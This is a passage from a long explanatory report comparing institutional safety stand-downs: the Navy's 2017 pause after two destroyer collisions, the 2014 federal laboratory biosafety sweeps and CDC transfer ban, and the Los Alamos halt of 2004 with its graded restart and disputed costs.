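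| Sailors on loan did not know the ship's steering consoles | Yes, by practicing a steering failure | The captain, then the Navy through a rule on requalifying |
| Crews were short of sleep | Yes, by asking them | The captain for watch hours, the fleet for workload |
| Bridge and radar teams worked badly together | Probably, in a realistic drill | The captain in part, and the training commands by changing the tests |
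| Certifications had lapsed | The crew already knew | The fleet, by giving ships time to train |
| Ships had too few trained people | The crew already knew | The Navy's personnel command, over years |
| Bridge equipment differed from ship to ship | Only by comparing ships | The engineering commands |

A good one-day halt might have caught problems like the confusion over the McCain's steering consoles. The ship's bridge had no posted procedure for transferring control between them, and an hour's drill in port could well have exposed the same confusion that caused the collision. But a drill exposes such a gap only if someone chooses to practice that failure. At Yokosuka the instructors taught general topics and came from the organization whose tests had missed the weaknesses. In February 2017 its assessors had noted communication problems on the Fitzgerald's bridge in most individual exercises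 but left the pattern out of their summary.

The certifications had been lapsing for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2015 that the schedules of cruisers and destroyers in Japan included no dedicated training time. Ships based in the United States had 26% of their schedules set aside for training. Pendleton (2017) told a Senate committee in *Navy Readiness* that 7% of the Japan-based crews' warfare certifications had expired by January 2015 and 37% by June 2017. The Defense Department agreed in 2015 to change the schedules and said it had drawn up new ones, but the Pacific Fleet was still reviewing them in August 2017. A halt could not have added to these findings. The ships needed somebody with authority to take them off missions so that crews could train.

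There is little evidence of what the pause itself uncovered. Richardson (2017), in *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea*, told the same committee on 19 September that the Navy had completed it and that it had renewed people's focus on safety, communication and professionalism. He mentioned commanders fighting over-confidence and complacency, but gave no count of hazards that crews found or corrected. The one specific result that Davidson's team recorded came from ashore. During their own pause, the commands that design and buy ships' equipment recognized some of the problems with bridges, where separate offices had been upgrading separate systems without treating the bridge as one control room.

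The team was skeptical of the method in general. It observed that after a major accident, Navy leaders typically order a pause, have a team investigate, and draw up a list of improvements. Performance improves for a while, but without a lasting program people forget the lessons, and the effort "may be chipping away at the margins". This criticism also applies to the team's own 58 recommendations.

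### What the Navy corrected

The fastest corrections above ship level changed who could send a ship to sea. By 19 September the Navy had started inspecting every ship based in Japan, and Richardson promised that any ship found deficient would not be given missions until it was certified as ready. If a certification expired, only the Pacific Fleet commander could now approve a waiver. The fleet was also creating a separate headquarters in Japan to oversee training, because the same commanders had been responsible for both preparing ships and using them.

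The other work took longer. Seven of the 58 recommendations were for immediate action or already under way, and the remaining 51 had deadlines between November 2017 and September 2018. They included new simulators, longer courses for officers and limits on how long sailors could work without rest. Some required only a study by the deadline, so meeting it would not have solved the problem. Pendleton reported that the Defense Department had generally agreed with 14 earlier GAO recommendations from the audits he cited but had implemented only one.

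By December 2018 the Navy had made significant progress in training crews to standard before they deployed, according to GAO's *Navy and Marine Corps* (2018). Problems with maintenance and personnel persisted. Shipyards had finished only 30% of ship maintenance on time since fiscal year 2012, and GAO expected the Navy's corrections to take years. Commanders could make time for training by changing schedules and refusing waivers, whereas repairs depend on shipyard capacity and crew sizes on recruiting. (Better training is also an effort, and does not by itself show that accidents fell afterwards.)

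### Three choices of scope

Richardson's order combined three choices that other institutions can make separately.

**All at once or staggered.** In a simultaneous halt every unit stops on the same day, while in a staggered one each unit stops for a short time within a longer period. The 2017 pause was staggered. If each Pacific command took one day out of the seven or so before Swift's deadline, about six in seven were working at any moment. This kept the fleet available, but the halt itself removed very little danger. Staggering therefore suits a review of how people work, but leaders who fear that the same failure could happen again anywhere tomorrow need to stop everyone at once.

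A safety stand-down can halt the entire institution or only the units where the evidence points. In 2017 the Navy had 277 ships. Stopping all of them for a day uses 277 ship-days, enough to give each of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan about 25 days of training. The comparison is rough, because a destroyer in Virginia cannot replace one in Japan overnight, and Davidson's team found that ships based in the United States were too stretched to make up the shortage. Still, it shows how much time a whole halt takes from units that have little to find. But a halt limited to ships would have left out the engineering commands ashore that recognized the bridge problems. The best choice in 2017 was probably to halt the ships in Japan for much longer than a day, together with every office ashore that scheduled, certified or equipped them.

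Ships in mid-ocean cannot simply stop, so some exemptions from a stand-down are hard to avoid. But an exemption for important work tends to cover the units with the least time to rest and train.

### When the busiest units are exempt

Clark expected missile defense to continue through the 2017 pause. Davidson's team attributed the surge in work since 2015 largely to missile defense and to missions that keep ships visible in the region. An exemption for top-priority missions would therefore have covered the work that had crowded out training.

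Such an exemption would also have been hard to limit. The team found that the Seventh Fleet received requirements from many sources without a ranking, so "every task was a priority", and a rule excusing only priority work would have excused everything. Letting each captain choose the date causes a milder version of the same problem, because a captain who cannot refuse a mission will probably schedule the review around it.

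The argument for exempting these ships is that other ships would have to do their work. With two destroyers out of action, the nine other cruisers and destroyers in Japan would each have had to do 22% more to cover the same missions alone, and the Antietam had also been under repair. Halting another ship would have increased the load on the rest, and fatigue had already contributed to both fatal collisions. Clark expected ships from Hawaii and the mainland to deploy for longer to fill the gap, which would have spread the same strain over more ships.

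This argument is strong against a month's halt but weak against a one-day halt, which takes up about 0.6% of the 162 days that a ship in the region spent at sea in 2016. A ship that cannot stop on a given day can usually stop within a few weeks, when another ship relieves it or it returns to port, so postponing its halt is nearly always better than excusing it. The postponement needs a fixed date and the approval of someone who does not depend on that ship for a mission. Otherwise the date will keep moving, as it did in the plans ships wrote for their expired certifications.

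When a unit skips the day, headquarters also loses information. One day of training probably does little for a tired crew, but the crew's answers to questions about sleep, missing people and skipped drills are very useful to whoever sets its schedule. If the most overworked units do not take part, the reports cover only the rest, and leaders may conclude that the institution is in better condition than it is.

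## What is done during the halt: the federal laboratories in 2014

In 2014, US federal laboratories that handle dangerous germs held a stand-down. Their main task was to search their own freezers, so they produced a count of the hazards they found. Admiral Richardson gave Congress no such count of the hazards that Navy crews found during their 2017 pause.

### Three incidents in one summer

On 5 June 2014 a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated anthrax bacteria with a process meant to kill them. The bacteria then went to other CDC laboratories, and some may still have been alive. The mistake potentially exposed more than 70 workers, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical research agency turns up five potentially harmful infectious agents*.

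Tom Frieden, CDC's director, told reporters in July that exposure to live anthrax now looked very unlikely. CDC and a Michigan state laboratory had repeated the process under worst-case conditions. It killed all the growing bacteria, but out of a huge number of spores, the bacterium's dormant form, a few survived. Frieden was more troubled by how the scientists had worked. According to the transcript in ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents* (2014), they had no approved study plan, sent the material out without confirming that it was dead, and should not have used anthrax for the experiment.

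Frieden also disclosed that CDC's influenza laboratory had sent a Department of Agriculture laboratory a mild strain of animal flu that it had unknowingly contaminated with H5N1, a dangerous bird flu. The department's scientists noticed that the virus was not behaving like a mild strain, and they identified H5N1 around 23 May. They told the CDC laboratory, but CDC's senior managers did not hear of it until 7 July.

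The third incident was the discovery of decades-old smallpox vials in a storage room of a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory on the Maryland campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By international agreement, only two laboratories, one of them at CDC, may keep the smallpox virus. Healio's *CDC halts transfer of select agents within, outside agency labs* (2014) reported that two of the vials held live virus and that scientists were still testing four others.

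Three incidents was not an unusual number. A group of scientists quoted in Evans (2014), *CDC, NIH lab lapses with deadly agents lead to calls*, put the average at more than two a week across the country's academic and government laboratories. But these incidents involved two of the country's best-known health agencies, and one of the errors was a repeat. In July CDC reported at least four earlier lapses in ten years, all caused by staff failing to kill a germ properly, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016). As with the three engine fires of 2026, the similarity pointed to a shared cause.

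### The memo of August 2014

Lisa Monaco, the president's homeland security adviser, and John Holdren, his science adviser, responded with a joint memo to every federal department and agency that works with infectious agents. The White House's *Ensuring Biosafety and Biosecurity in U.S. Laboratories* (2014), the first public announcement, gives its date as 19 August, but its later post on the results, *Enhancing Biosafety and Biosecurity in the United States*, gives 18 August. The officials most likely dated the memo the 18th, as Nextgov's *White House Tells Federal Labs to Take Stock* reports, and sent it on the 19th. They made it public on 28 August.

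Monaco and Holdren urged each agency to hold a "safety stand-down" within 30 days and to document what it had done by 15 October, Safety+Health reported. Laboratories were to review their safety protocols, inventory the germs they kept, and raise awareness of biosecurity among researchers. Monaco and Holdren asked senior leaders to give the review "significant, dedicated time", according to a memo quoted in CIDRAP's *News Scan for Aug 29, 2014*. They also asked outside laboratories with federal funding to take part voluntarily.

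The government's request for a stand-down was not enforceable, and nobody would face consequences for ignoring it, according to an email from Carol Blum of the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities. Mason (2014) forwarded the email to colleagues in *Government-wide Biosafety Stand-Down*. Blum's account drew on a conversation between another university association and government officials on 26 August. The plan at that point was to suspend research on the most dangerous germs for about 24 hours while staff inventoried their freezers and cold rooms.

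The suspension of research seems to have been dropped. The memo that the White House published two days later gave the stand-down's possible length as "several days". In the passages that the White House and the press quoted, Monaco and Holdren asked for time, reviews and inventories, but did not tell anyone to stop research.

### How much work stopped

Federal laboratories probably stopped very little work during the 2014 stand-down. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the United States* (2014), the U.S. government's summary of the results, published on 16 December, covers many agencies but mentions only two halts. The Department of Energy's national laboratories paused their work with select agents until they had finished searching. Select agents are germs and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, and anyone who keeps them must register with the Federal Select Agent Program.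 CDC stopped sending biological material out of its highest-containment laboratories, but its director, Tom Frieden, had imposed that ban in July, before the memo calling for the stand-down.

NIH began its search after the smallpox discovery in July. In late August it declared September National Biosafety Stewardship Month, and its *Notice of National Biosafety Stewardship Month and Health and Safety Requirements* (2014) informed the institutions it funds. MSK Library's *What Did You do for National Biosafety Stewardship Month?* lists NIH's promises for its own laboratories, including re-examining its policies and conducting inventories. On 5 September Francis Collins, the NIH director, told staff that the "comprehensive search" would continue. Nothing in these announcements points to a general halt, so NIH's scientists most likely continued their experiments during the search.

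Outside laboratories responded similarly. The University of Kentucky asked its lead researchers to "take the time" to list their agents and toxins, re-examine their procedures and check their training, but did not mention stopping work. The University of Michigan asked each biological laboratory to set aside time for an inventory and a policy review. Popular Science's *NIH to Scientists* noted that the stewardship month was optional for outside laboratories.

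The 2014 event was mostly a review without a halt, like the submarine force's in 2007. A general halt would have come at an awkward time, because the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was growing and some of the same agencies were working on it. Stopping all research for the whole search would also have meant losing weeks of work. According to the government's summary, ten of the 27 confirmed discoveries came after the 30 days had run out, the last on 7 October.

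Stopping work helps a search because samples stay where they are while people count them. The Department of Energy paused only work with the materials that searchers most needed to find, which looks like a sensible middle course.

### Reflection, search and redesign

At the laboratories, the term "stand-down" covered three kinds of work that differ in how long they take and what evidence they leave.

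Reflection and retraining make people think about how they work. CDC held sessions and set up a website and mailing list where laboratory staff could raise suggestions and concerns. Its parent department put 200 safety staff through an online course on reducing biological risks. At Plum Island, the Department of Homeland Security's animal disease center, all staff completed extra training even though nobody had found improperly stored material there. In Scientific American's *Poor Oversight Catches Up with High-Security Infectious Agent and Disease Labs*, Scott Becker, who headed the Association of Public Health Laboratories, recommended that every institution discuss the question "Could this happen here?" and go through its freezers at least once a year.

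A sweep is a search of every room, store or system for unrecorded hazards. In 2014, staff searched freezers, cold rooms and storage areas, compared the contents with the inventories, and reported any select agent kept in a place not registered for it. CDC's *Next Steps* reports a search of about 1,000 rooms containing more than 8 million samples. A search like this takes weeks, and staff can do most of it without judging anyone's work.

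Redesign changes the procedures that allowed the hazard to arise. Many of the stray samples found in the sweeps had belonged to people who had since left, and nobody had taken over responsibility for the samples. Blum had described how a researcher moves or retires and leaves germs behind so that junior colleagues can finish their work, and how the samples stay in the freezer when those colleagues leave too. In February 2015, CDC addressed this problem by adopting a procedure that makes departing scientists account for what they have stored.

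Most of the redesign lasted much longer than the stand-down. In December 2014 the FDA planned a single database of its stored biological materials. It introduced an electronic system in October 2015 and did not expect to have it fully in place until late 2016. CDC launched a central inventory in March 2015 and expected to take about two years to extend it to all its laboratories. NIH moved faster, setting up a database of hazardous agents in long-term storage in September 2014, during the stand-down. By March 2015 its inspectors were recording spot checks of inventories at every annual audit.

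When the memo came out, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, welcomed it as a small first step but expected it to have little effect unless many other changes, not yet specified, followed.

### What the sweeps found

Staff from 11 departments and agencies searched more than 4,000 facilities, which held over 40 million samples. They sent 38 reports to the Federal Select Agent Program, which confirmed that 27 involved select agents in unregistered places. The other 11 involved weakened strains, licensed vaccine, samples containing no agent, or amounts of toxin too small for the rules to cover.

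| Agency | Confirmed | Ruled out | Examples among the confirmed finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | 10 | 9 | Bird flu virus, *Brucella* bacteria, 13–20 g of the poison ricin |
| CDC | 8 | 0 | 100 vials, some with anthrax, plague or botulism bacteria |
| NIH | 3 | 2 | 5 g of ricin, botulinum toxin |
| FDA | 2 | 0 | Botulism bacteria, a staphylococcal toxin |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 2 | 0 | Two vials of *Brucella* |
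| US Geological Survey | 2 | 0 | A bird carrying an encephalitis virus |
| Total | 27 | 11 | |

No other federal body reported a discovery. The Environmental Protection Agency searched all its laboratories in September and found no unregistered agents, according to its open letter to contractors and grant recipients (EPA, 2014).

Laboratories had kept all of the material in secure space, and the government saw no sign that it had exposed anybody. The program passed the reports to the FBI, which opened no investigation. Some samples were labeled with outdated names for germs, and some dated from decades before the select-agent rules. Staff destroyed the material, moved it to registered laboratories or, for some toxins, reduced the stock to a permitted amount.

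Three of the 27 discoveries, one at the FDA and two at NIH, came before the memo, during searches that followed the smallpox find. CDC's search had also begun in July. The memo may therefore have had its main effect on agencies that had not had an incident, especially the Department of Agriculture, which made all ten of its discoveries in September and October.

Fifteen more reports came from 13 organizations outside the federal government that had searched their own stores. The program made sure the organizations destroyed the agents or transferred them to a registered holder. A rate cannot be calculated from these reports because the government did not publish how many outside laboratories had searched and found nothing.

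### Why a sweep can be counted

A sweep compares what is in the freezer with what is on the register, and any mismatch is a find. Two people looking at the same vial will normally agree on whether it counts. Outsiders can also check the result. NIH announced in September 2014 that it had found five select agents, including plague and tularemia bacteria. The Federal Select Agent Program later ruled that the plague and tularemia samples were strains the rules did not cover, and NIH's total fell to three. This check was less independent for CDC, which helps run the program. Comparing the total with the number of samples searched gives a rate, which for CDC's 100 vials was about one in 80,000.

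A discussion leaves no record comparable to the register. People may leave a meeting more careful than they were, but nobody recorded how careful they had been before, and the effect may fade within weeks. An institution can count attendance. The Department of Homeland Security's biodefense center audited its training records and found that all its staff had completed the mandatory training. That is reassuring but, like the Navy's navigation certificates, does not show that people can do the job. Discussions can still reveal problems that an inventory would miss, such as a shortcut that everybody takes. An institution could count these if it wrote down each problem that staff raised and what became of it. CDC asked its laboratory staff for concerns, but neither its report nor the government's summary gives a tally.

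A count of finds does not tell anyone how many hazards the searchers missed. An agency with no finds may have tidy freezers or may have searched badly. One way to tell is to search part of the space twice, with separate teams. If the first team finds $n_1$ items, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ items appear on both lists, the total number $N$ is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the first team finds 20 items and the second finds 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 15 items are also 60% of everything there, the total is 25. Together the teams found 23 different items, so about two are still missing. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all items are equally easy to find. Old vials at the back of a freezer are hard for everybody to find, so the true total is probably higher. NIH planned a check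 of this general kind, with spot checks to confirm that its first inventory had missed nothing.

### Errors that the stand-down missed

Of the three incidents that prompted the memo, a sweep could have caught only the smallpox vials. The anthrax was on record, and staff believed it was dead. The flu sample was properly documented, but the tube held something else. Searchers in 2014 examined "inventory and documentation" for 40 million samples, which would not reveal such a mismatch.

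The next two errors were similar. In late December 2014, days after the government published its summary, CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had apparently sent out the wrong Ebola samples and might have exposed staff to live virus. In May 2015 the Department of Defense reported that one of its laboratories had shipped live anthrax to others because its procedure for killing the spores was inadequate. Baldor reported for the Associated Press that the shipments had gone to dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad. The department's investigators confirmed that the laboratory had failed to kill germs properly for as long as ten years.

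The faulty work was therefore going on during the stand-down, in which the Department of Defense took part. The department's laboratory leaders reviewed their operating procedures, training and inventories, and many decided to search their stores more often. The department reported no unregistered agents, which may well have been true, since the laboratory's mistake was in how it killed the anthrax.

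A better stand-down might have caught the Army's error. In July 2014, Frieden had ordered a review of how every CDC laboratory that handles dangerous germs kills them before sending them out. The three steps in the memo did not include such a review. If Monaco and Holdren had given every agency the same instruction, the Army would at least have had a reason to look at the right procedure, though that might not have been enough. GAO attributed the lapses of 2014 and 2015 partly to gaps in scientific knowledge of how to inactivate these germs. A few surviving spores are also easy to miss. If ten live spores are scattered through a batch and staff test a twentieth of it, the chance that the tested portion contains none of them is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

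Army Secretary John McHugh responded with another stand-down, suspending operations at four laboratories and ordering a review of nine. In September 2015 the Department of Defense told all its laboratories that work with select agents to carry out a safety review and report within ten days. That review led to no recommendations, though a working group continued to study the laboratories' responses. In July, a committee had made 22 recommendations after spending about two months on one subject, killing anthrax spores. The difference suggests that a review finds more when it starts from a specific failure.

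### How many recommendations the agencies carried out

Agencies and their advisers wrote the detailed redesign proposals in separate reviews during and after the stand-down. GAO, the congressional auditor that had criticized the Navy's schedules, examined the progress the agencies had made by the end of 2015.

| Body | Recommendations | Date of the last review | Carried out by late 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
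| CDC | 157 | February 2015 | 91 (58%) |
| NIH | 10 | April 2015 | All |
| FDA | 27 | July 2015 | 6 (22%) |
| Department of Defense | 22 | July 2015 | 1 (5%) |

The agencies reported these progress figures themselves. CDC's total combines 42 recommendations from its reports on the anthrax, flu and Ebola errors, 96 from an internal working group and 19 from outside advisers. The percentages for the FDA and the Department of Defense are low partly because both started late and had had only a few months to make progress.

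GAO was more concerned about the plans for the rest. The plans from CDC, the Department of Defense and the Army each lacked completion dates for some items. Without a date, nobody can tell whether a recommendation is late, and nothing prompts senior officials to ask about it.

At four of the eight departments with high-containment laboratories, senior officials did not routinely receive reports of safety incidents. In July 2015, a year after Frieden learned of the flu contamination six weeks late, CDC issued procedures for reporting incidents, but by December it had not added them to its agency-wide policy. It planned to start sending inspection results to its senior officials in January 2016.

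The White House's longer review, which Monaco and Holdren announced with the stand-down, ended in October 2015, 14 months after the memo. Its report is 187 pages long and sets deadlines for the laboratories, according to Scientific American's *White House Issues Recommendations on Improving Biosafety at Federal Labs*.

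## What must be shown before work restarts

A stand-down can end after a set time or once someone has shown that the work meets a stated requirement. The Navy's short halts of 2006 and 2017 ended after a set time, and squadrons and ships that had spent that time on the review went back to normal work whatever problems had come to light. The Air Force's halt of its T-38 jets in May 2026 required an inspection of each aircraft before it could fly. The Army's halt of April 2023 fell between the two, since aviators had to finish extra training but could do so largely by attending.

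With a fixed restart date, everyone knows when the halt will end, no official can hold a unit back, and leaders can work out the cost in advance. This suits a halt meant to give people time to think. But if leaders suspect that the work itself is dangerous, reaching the date gives them no reason to believe that the danger has gone.

The value of a restart condition depends on the evidence it requires. Attendance at a training session is weak evidence, a written procedure is somewhat better, and a demonstration in front of a witness is better again. A long record of safe results would be best, but it takes too long to build. Suppose a process for killing bacteria fails once in 100 samples. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% only at 299 samples. A laboratory that handles 500 samples a year would need about seven months of normal work to collect that evidence,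 which it can't do while halted. Restart conditions therefore mostly test how people work.

It also matters who judges the evidence. The managers of the halted work are harmed by the delay, so they have a reason to accept weak evidence. An outside official would share the blame for an accident but loses nothing from the delay, and so may ask for more evidence than is needed.

The institution can restart all work at once or in order of risk. In a graded restart, the least dangerous work resumes first after light checks, and more dangerous work follows after stricter ones.

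### The CDC transfer ban of 2014

CDC closed its bioterrorism response laboratory on 16 June 2014, after the anthrax incident there. The laboratory had checked its material for surviving bacteria before sending it out. The method it had borrowed recommended waiting 48 hours for bacteria to grow, but its scientists looked after only 24 and saw no growth on any of 16 plates. Equipment trouble then delayed disposing of the plates, and eight days later a scientist noticed that anthrax had grown on one. These details come from a staff memo, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident"* (2014). CDC locked the laboratory's scientists out of its stocks of select agents and reassigned its head. The restrictions would last until the laboratory had passed a series of reviews and made changes to prevent a repeat.

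On 11 July Frieden went further and banned all biological material from leaving CDC's high-containment laboratories, even for another CDC laboratory. High-containment laboratories are those at the top two of the four US biosafety levels. Although the ban was strictly a moratorium, it is one of the clearest examples of a condition restart, because CDC required each laboratory to earn its own approval. Approval that each halted item must get before anyone uses it again is called re-certification.

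According to a CDC release in Infection Control Today, each laboratory had to show that trained and supervised people were actually following its procedures at the critical steps, such as killing a germ. It also had to add a second safeguard at those steps. When the tuberculosis laboratory heated bacteria to kill them, for example, a second technician had to watch the temperature and time, and both technicians had to sign. CDC's internal auditors would also make unannounced inspections.

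The conditions directly addressed the mistake behind the anthrax incident. Each laboratory wrote its own plan, because they handled different germs and no single set of rules could cover them all. A working group of CDC staff reviewed the plans one by one. The first clearance required approval from every member of the group, then from Michael Bell, the new director of laboratory safety, and then from Frieden.

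CDC let laboratories that supported patient care restart first. The clinical tuberculosis laboratory resumed transfers on 24 July, 13 days after the ban began. It had processed more than 500 specimens the year before, according to Fox News' *CDC resumes transfers from tuberculosis lab after anthrax mishap* (2014). The laboratory sends killed bacteria to a lower-level laboratory for a genetic test that shows within two days which drugs will work on a patient, whereas older tests took weeks. CDC therefore set the order of its reviews by both the danger of the work and the harm that waiting would cause. The two laboratories involved in the incidents stayed closed.

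Discover's *Safety Lapses Lead to CDC Lockdown* reports that the ban covered 23 laboratories and that about a dozen had reopened by August, so roughly half had cleared the review within seven weeks at most. On 15 August, CDC (2014) said the ban would remain in force until the laboratory-by-laboratory review was complete. The ban's narrow scope limited disruption. AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014) reported that the closures would not affect disease surveillance or reference testing.

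The people who judged whether work could restart all worked for CDC. UTMB (2014) noted the appointment of a new group of 11 outside experts, but they could only advise. Outsiders can notice problems that insiders have stopped seeing. When Department of Agriculture inspectors visited CDC in late June, they found anthrax in unlocked refrigerators in an open hallway, with the key still in one of the locks. They also had to track down missing containers.

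### A cleared method and the wrong tubes

The Ebola error of December 2014 shows that an approval can cover too little. The working group had reviewed and approved the method that one of CDC's highest-level laboratories used to kill the virus in its samples, and the staff followed that method on the day. CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015) describes what went wrong outside that method.

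The scientists were taking two swabs a day from each guinea pig. One went into a tube of liquid that kills the virus, and the other into a tube of liquid that preserves it for later study. Both liquids were clear and the tubes were the same make. Only a printed label and a blue cap marked the tubes for live virus, and the caps were off because the swabs stuck out. On 22 December a technician who normally had help with this task did it alone, put the killed samples in the freezer and left the preserved ones out. A second technician mistook these for the killed samples and prepared them for removal. A scientist on the team carried them to a lower-level laboratory, where the second technician worked on them. Later tests suggested that the samples had held no live virus, and the second technician did not fall ill.

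CDC's investigators found that nobody had approved a written plan for the whole experiment, because the rules did not require one. They also found that the branch had not fully adopted two of the safeguards introduced since the summer: a certificate that both sides sign when material changes hands, and a second check on critical steps, for which the branch was still installing cameras. Either might have made the mix-up less likely. In effect, CDC had let the material move because one procedure was good, while the rest of the new system was unfinished.

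CDC set a tougher condition the second time. The branch had to have both safeguards working before it resumed full operations in the laboratory. CDC also promised a review by an independent outside group once the branch had carried out all the recommendations.

### Los Alamos, 2004

The director of Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped nearly all its work on 16 July 2004. On 7 July staff had reported two classified computer disks missing, and on 14 July a laser had partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The fullest account of the halt is GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

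The missing disks had never existed. According to GAO, an official investigation found that staff had entered inventory numbers for two disks that were never made, and that the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the mistake. SecurityInfoWatch gives the same conclusion. So no secrets had been lost, but the halt had other grounds. Laboratory officials said that in both the disk case and the laser case, people had broken the rules and then tried to cover it up.

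Managers also pointed to a worsening trend, as reportable incidents rose from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. That rise alone is weak evidence, because under the Poisson model two equally risky years would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

Within days, laboratory managers and NNSA officials sorted the work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. The level decided what its staff had to show and who could let them restart:

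| Risk level | Activities | Required before restart | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low: office work, unclassified computing | 341 | A one-to-one meeting with each employee, set reading and training | A laboratory associate director |
| 2, moderate: light laboratory work, routine industrial work | 25 | A self-assessment, urgent problems fixed, a check by a review board | The laboratory's director and NNSA's local manager |
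| 3, high: nuclear materials, classified disks | 18 | The same, plus an independent review of the facility | The same two; for disks, the deputy secretary of energy as well |

The review board consisted of senior laboratory managers and NNSA officials. Reviewers across the laboratory found 3,477 problems. They treated 430 as urgent, to be fixed before restart, and left the other 3,047 for later. This division was probably the main reason the halt did not last years, but it also left most of the known problems unfixed when work resumed.

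Low-risk activities restarted quickly. Three-quarters had approval by 31 July, and the rest followed within three weeks:

| Date | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2004 | 100% | | |
| 25 October 2004 | 100% | 83% | 21% |
| 16 December 2004 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| 3 February 2005 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 27 May 2005 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The halt officially lasted 315 days, a little over ten months. SecurityInfoWatch reports that it lasted seven months, ending in February 2005, and that many workers were back at normal duties after the first month. The difference probably comes from work that was exempt because managers judged it critical to the laboratory's mission or safety, including explosive tests for the weapons program. This work continued throughout under special NNSA oversight, and some of it was not approved to run without that oversight until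 May. The exemption only postponed the review, so the busiest and most hazardous work still had to meet the same conditions as everything else.

A wider halt over the same missing disks had a much simpler condition for restarting, and each site could tell exactly when it had met it. On 23 July the Department of Energy told every site that used such disks and drives to stop until it had counted them and confirmed that they were secure. Almost all had resumed within six weeks, at a reported cost of $13.2 million. Los Alamos had to do much more. It destroyed about 15,000 items and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults, the last of which did not open until January 2005.

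Many scientists resented the halt. In 2001 an internal task force had already reported that employees saw safety and security rules as an obstacle to their science. Brad Holian, a physicist at the laboratory, argued in *Physics Today* in December 2004 that its safety record was no worse than that of comparable institutions. NNSA's local manager, by contrast, thought the laboratory was ten years behind other Energy Department sites in safe working practices. The director, Pete Nanos, left in May 2005, shortly before the halt officially ended.

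If employees' attitudes caused the incidents, as officials told GAO, the restart conditions could hardly test for that. When a supervisor asked for a commitment to the rules, an employee could give it without meaning it. In June 2005, days after the halt ended, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One went to hospital but did not tell management for seven weeks.

### What ten months cost

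The laboratory estimated that the halt cost $121 million, and NNSA estimated no more than $370 million. At the laboratory's spending rate of about $2 billion a year, those figures equal roughly three and ten weeks of its budget. GAO concluded that neither estimate was accurate and that nobody could now calculate the true cost, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the stand-down.

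The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat a team that had partly restarted. GAO illustrates this with an imaginary team whose labor costs $10,000 a day, of which 40% goes on low-risk work, 50% on moderate and 10% on high. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory counted $6,000 a day as the cost of the halt. Once the moderate work resumed too, it counted $1,000. NNSA counted the full $10,000 until the last activity had restarted, because it could not verify who was doing what. It also added a full share of the laboratory's support costs, such as administration:

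| Cost, in millions of dollars | Laboratory | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labor on research programs | 74 | 196 |
| Labor on support functions | 23 | Included below |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Share of support costs | 0 | 154 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

If the laboratory had included support costs in full, its estimate would have risen to about $155 million. That is probably closer to the truth than NNSA's figure, which NNSA itself called an overstatement. But the laboratory's method also had faults. For instance, it counted scientists as working normally when they were writing papers and clearing backlogs because they could not run experiments.

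GAO's imaginary team can also show how much a graded restart saves. Suppose it got approval for each kind of work on the last possible date: day 33 for low risk, day 153 for moderate and day 315 for high. Counted the laboratory's way, the halt would cost the team

$$4{,}000 \times 33 + 5{,}000 \times 153 + 1{,}000 \times 315 \approx \$1.2 \text{ million.}$$

If the whole team had waited until its most dangerous work was approved, the cost would have been about $3.15 million. Grading the restart by risk saves about 60% of that, and the saving is larger when a smaller share of the work is high-risk.

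Both estimates leave out delays. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 components for nuclear weapons because they needed a part from Los Alamos. A plutonium-processing project lost $14 million and up to 18 months on one of its demonstrations. Los Alamos canceled training for some international nuclear inspectors, who went into the field without it. Managers used exemptions to avoid the worst of these losses. One exemption allowed a shipment of test fuel to France that would otherwise have faced years of delay and an extra $1 billion in costs.

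Almost all programs had recovered by September 2005, partly by squeezing their schedules. One group planned to make 12 months' worth of weapon parts in 10 months. Staff who ran computer simulations worked overtime to catch up, and some programs cut the time for analyzing test results. A long halt can therefore create the kind of pressure that leads people to skip precautions.

The cost of a stand-down is easier to account for if the institution prepares beforehand. Los Alamos said that recording stand-down time would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes during the halt, and that reconstructing it later would have taken 16,000 hours of work. GAO recommended that the Energy Department's contractors set up such codes for any future stand-down.

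Who pays for a halt also affects how long it lasts, because an institution that must pay for its own halts has a reason to end them early or never start them. The government reimbursed most of the cost of the Los Alamos stand-down, on the grounds that the contract allowed stand-downs and that NNSA had been involved in every major decision. It proposed to refuse $14.3 million, including $8 million in pay for the first two days. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*, the chairman, Joe Barton, supported the stand-down but, understandably, objected to taxpayers paying for it.

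### Fort Detrick, 2025

At the end of April 2025, NIH called a safety stand-down at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where scientists study Ebola and other dangerous viruses in high-containment laboratories. It stopped all research and allowed only essential staff inside. NIH said it did so because personnel problems among contract staff had compromised the facility's safety culture.

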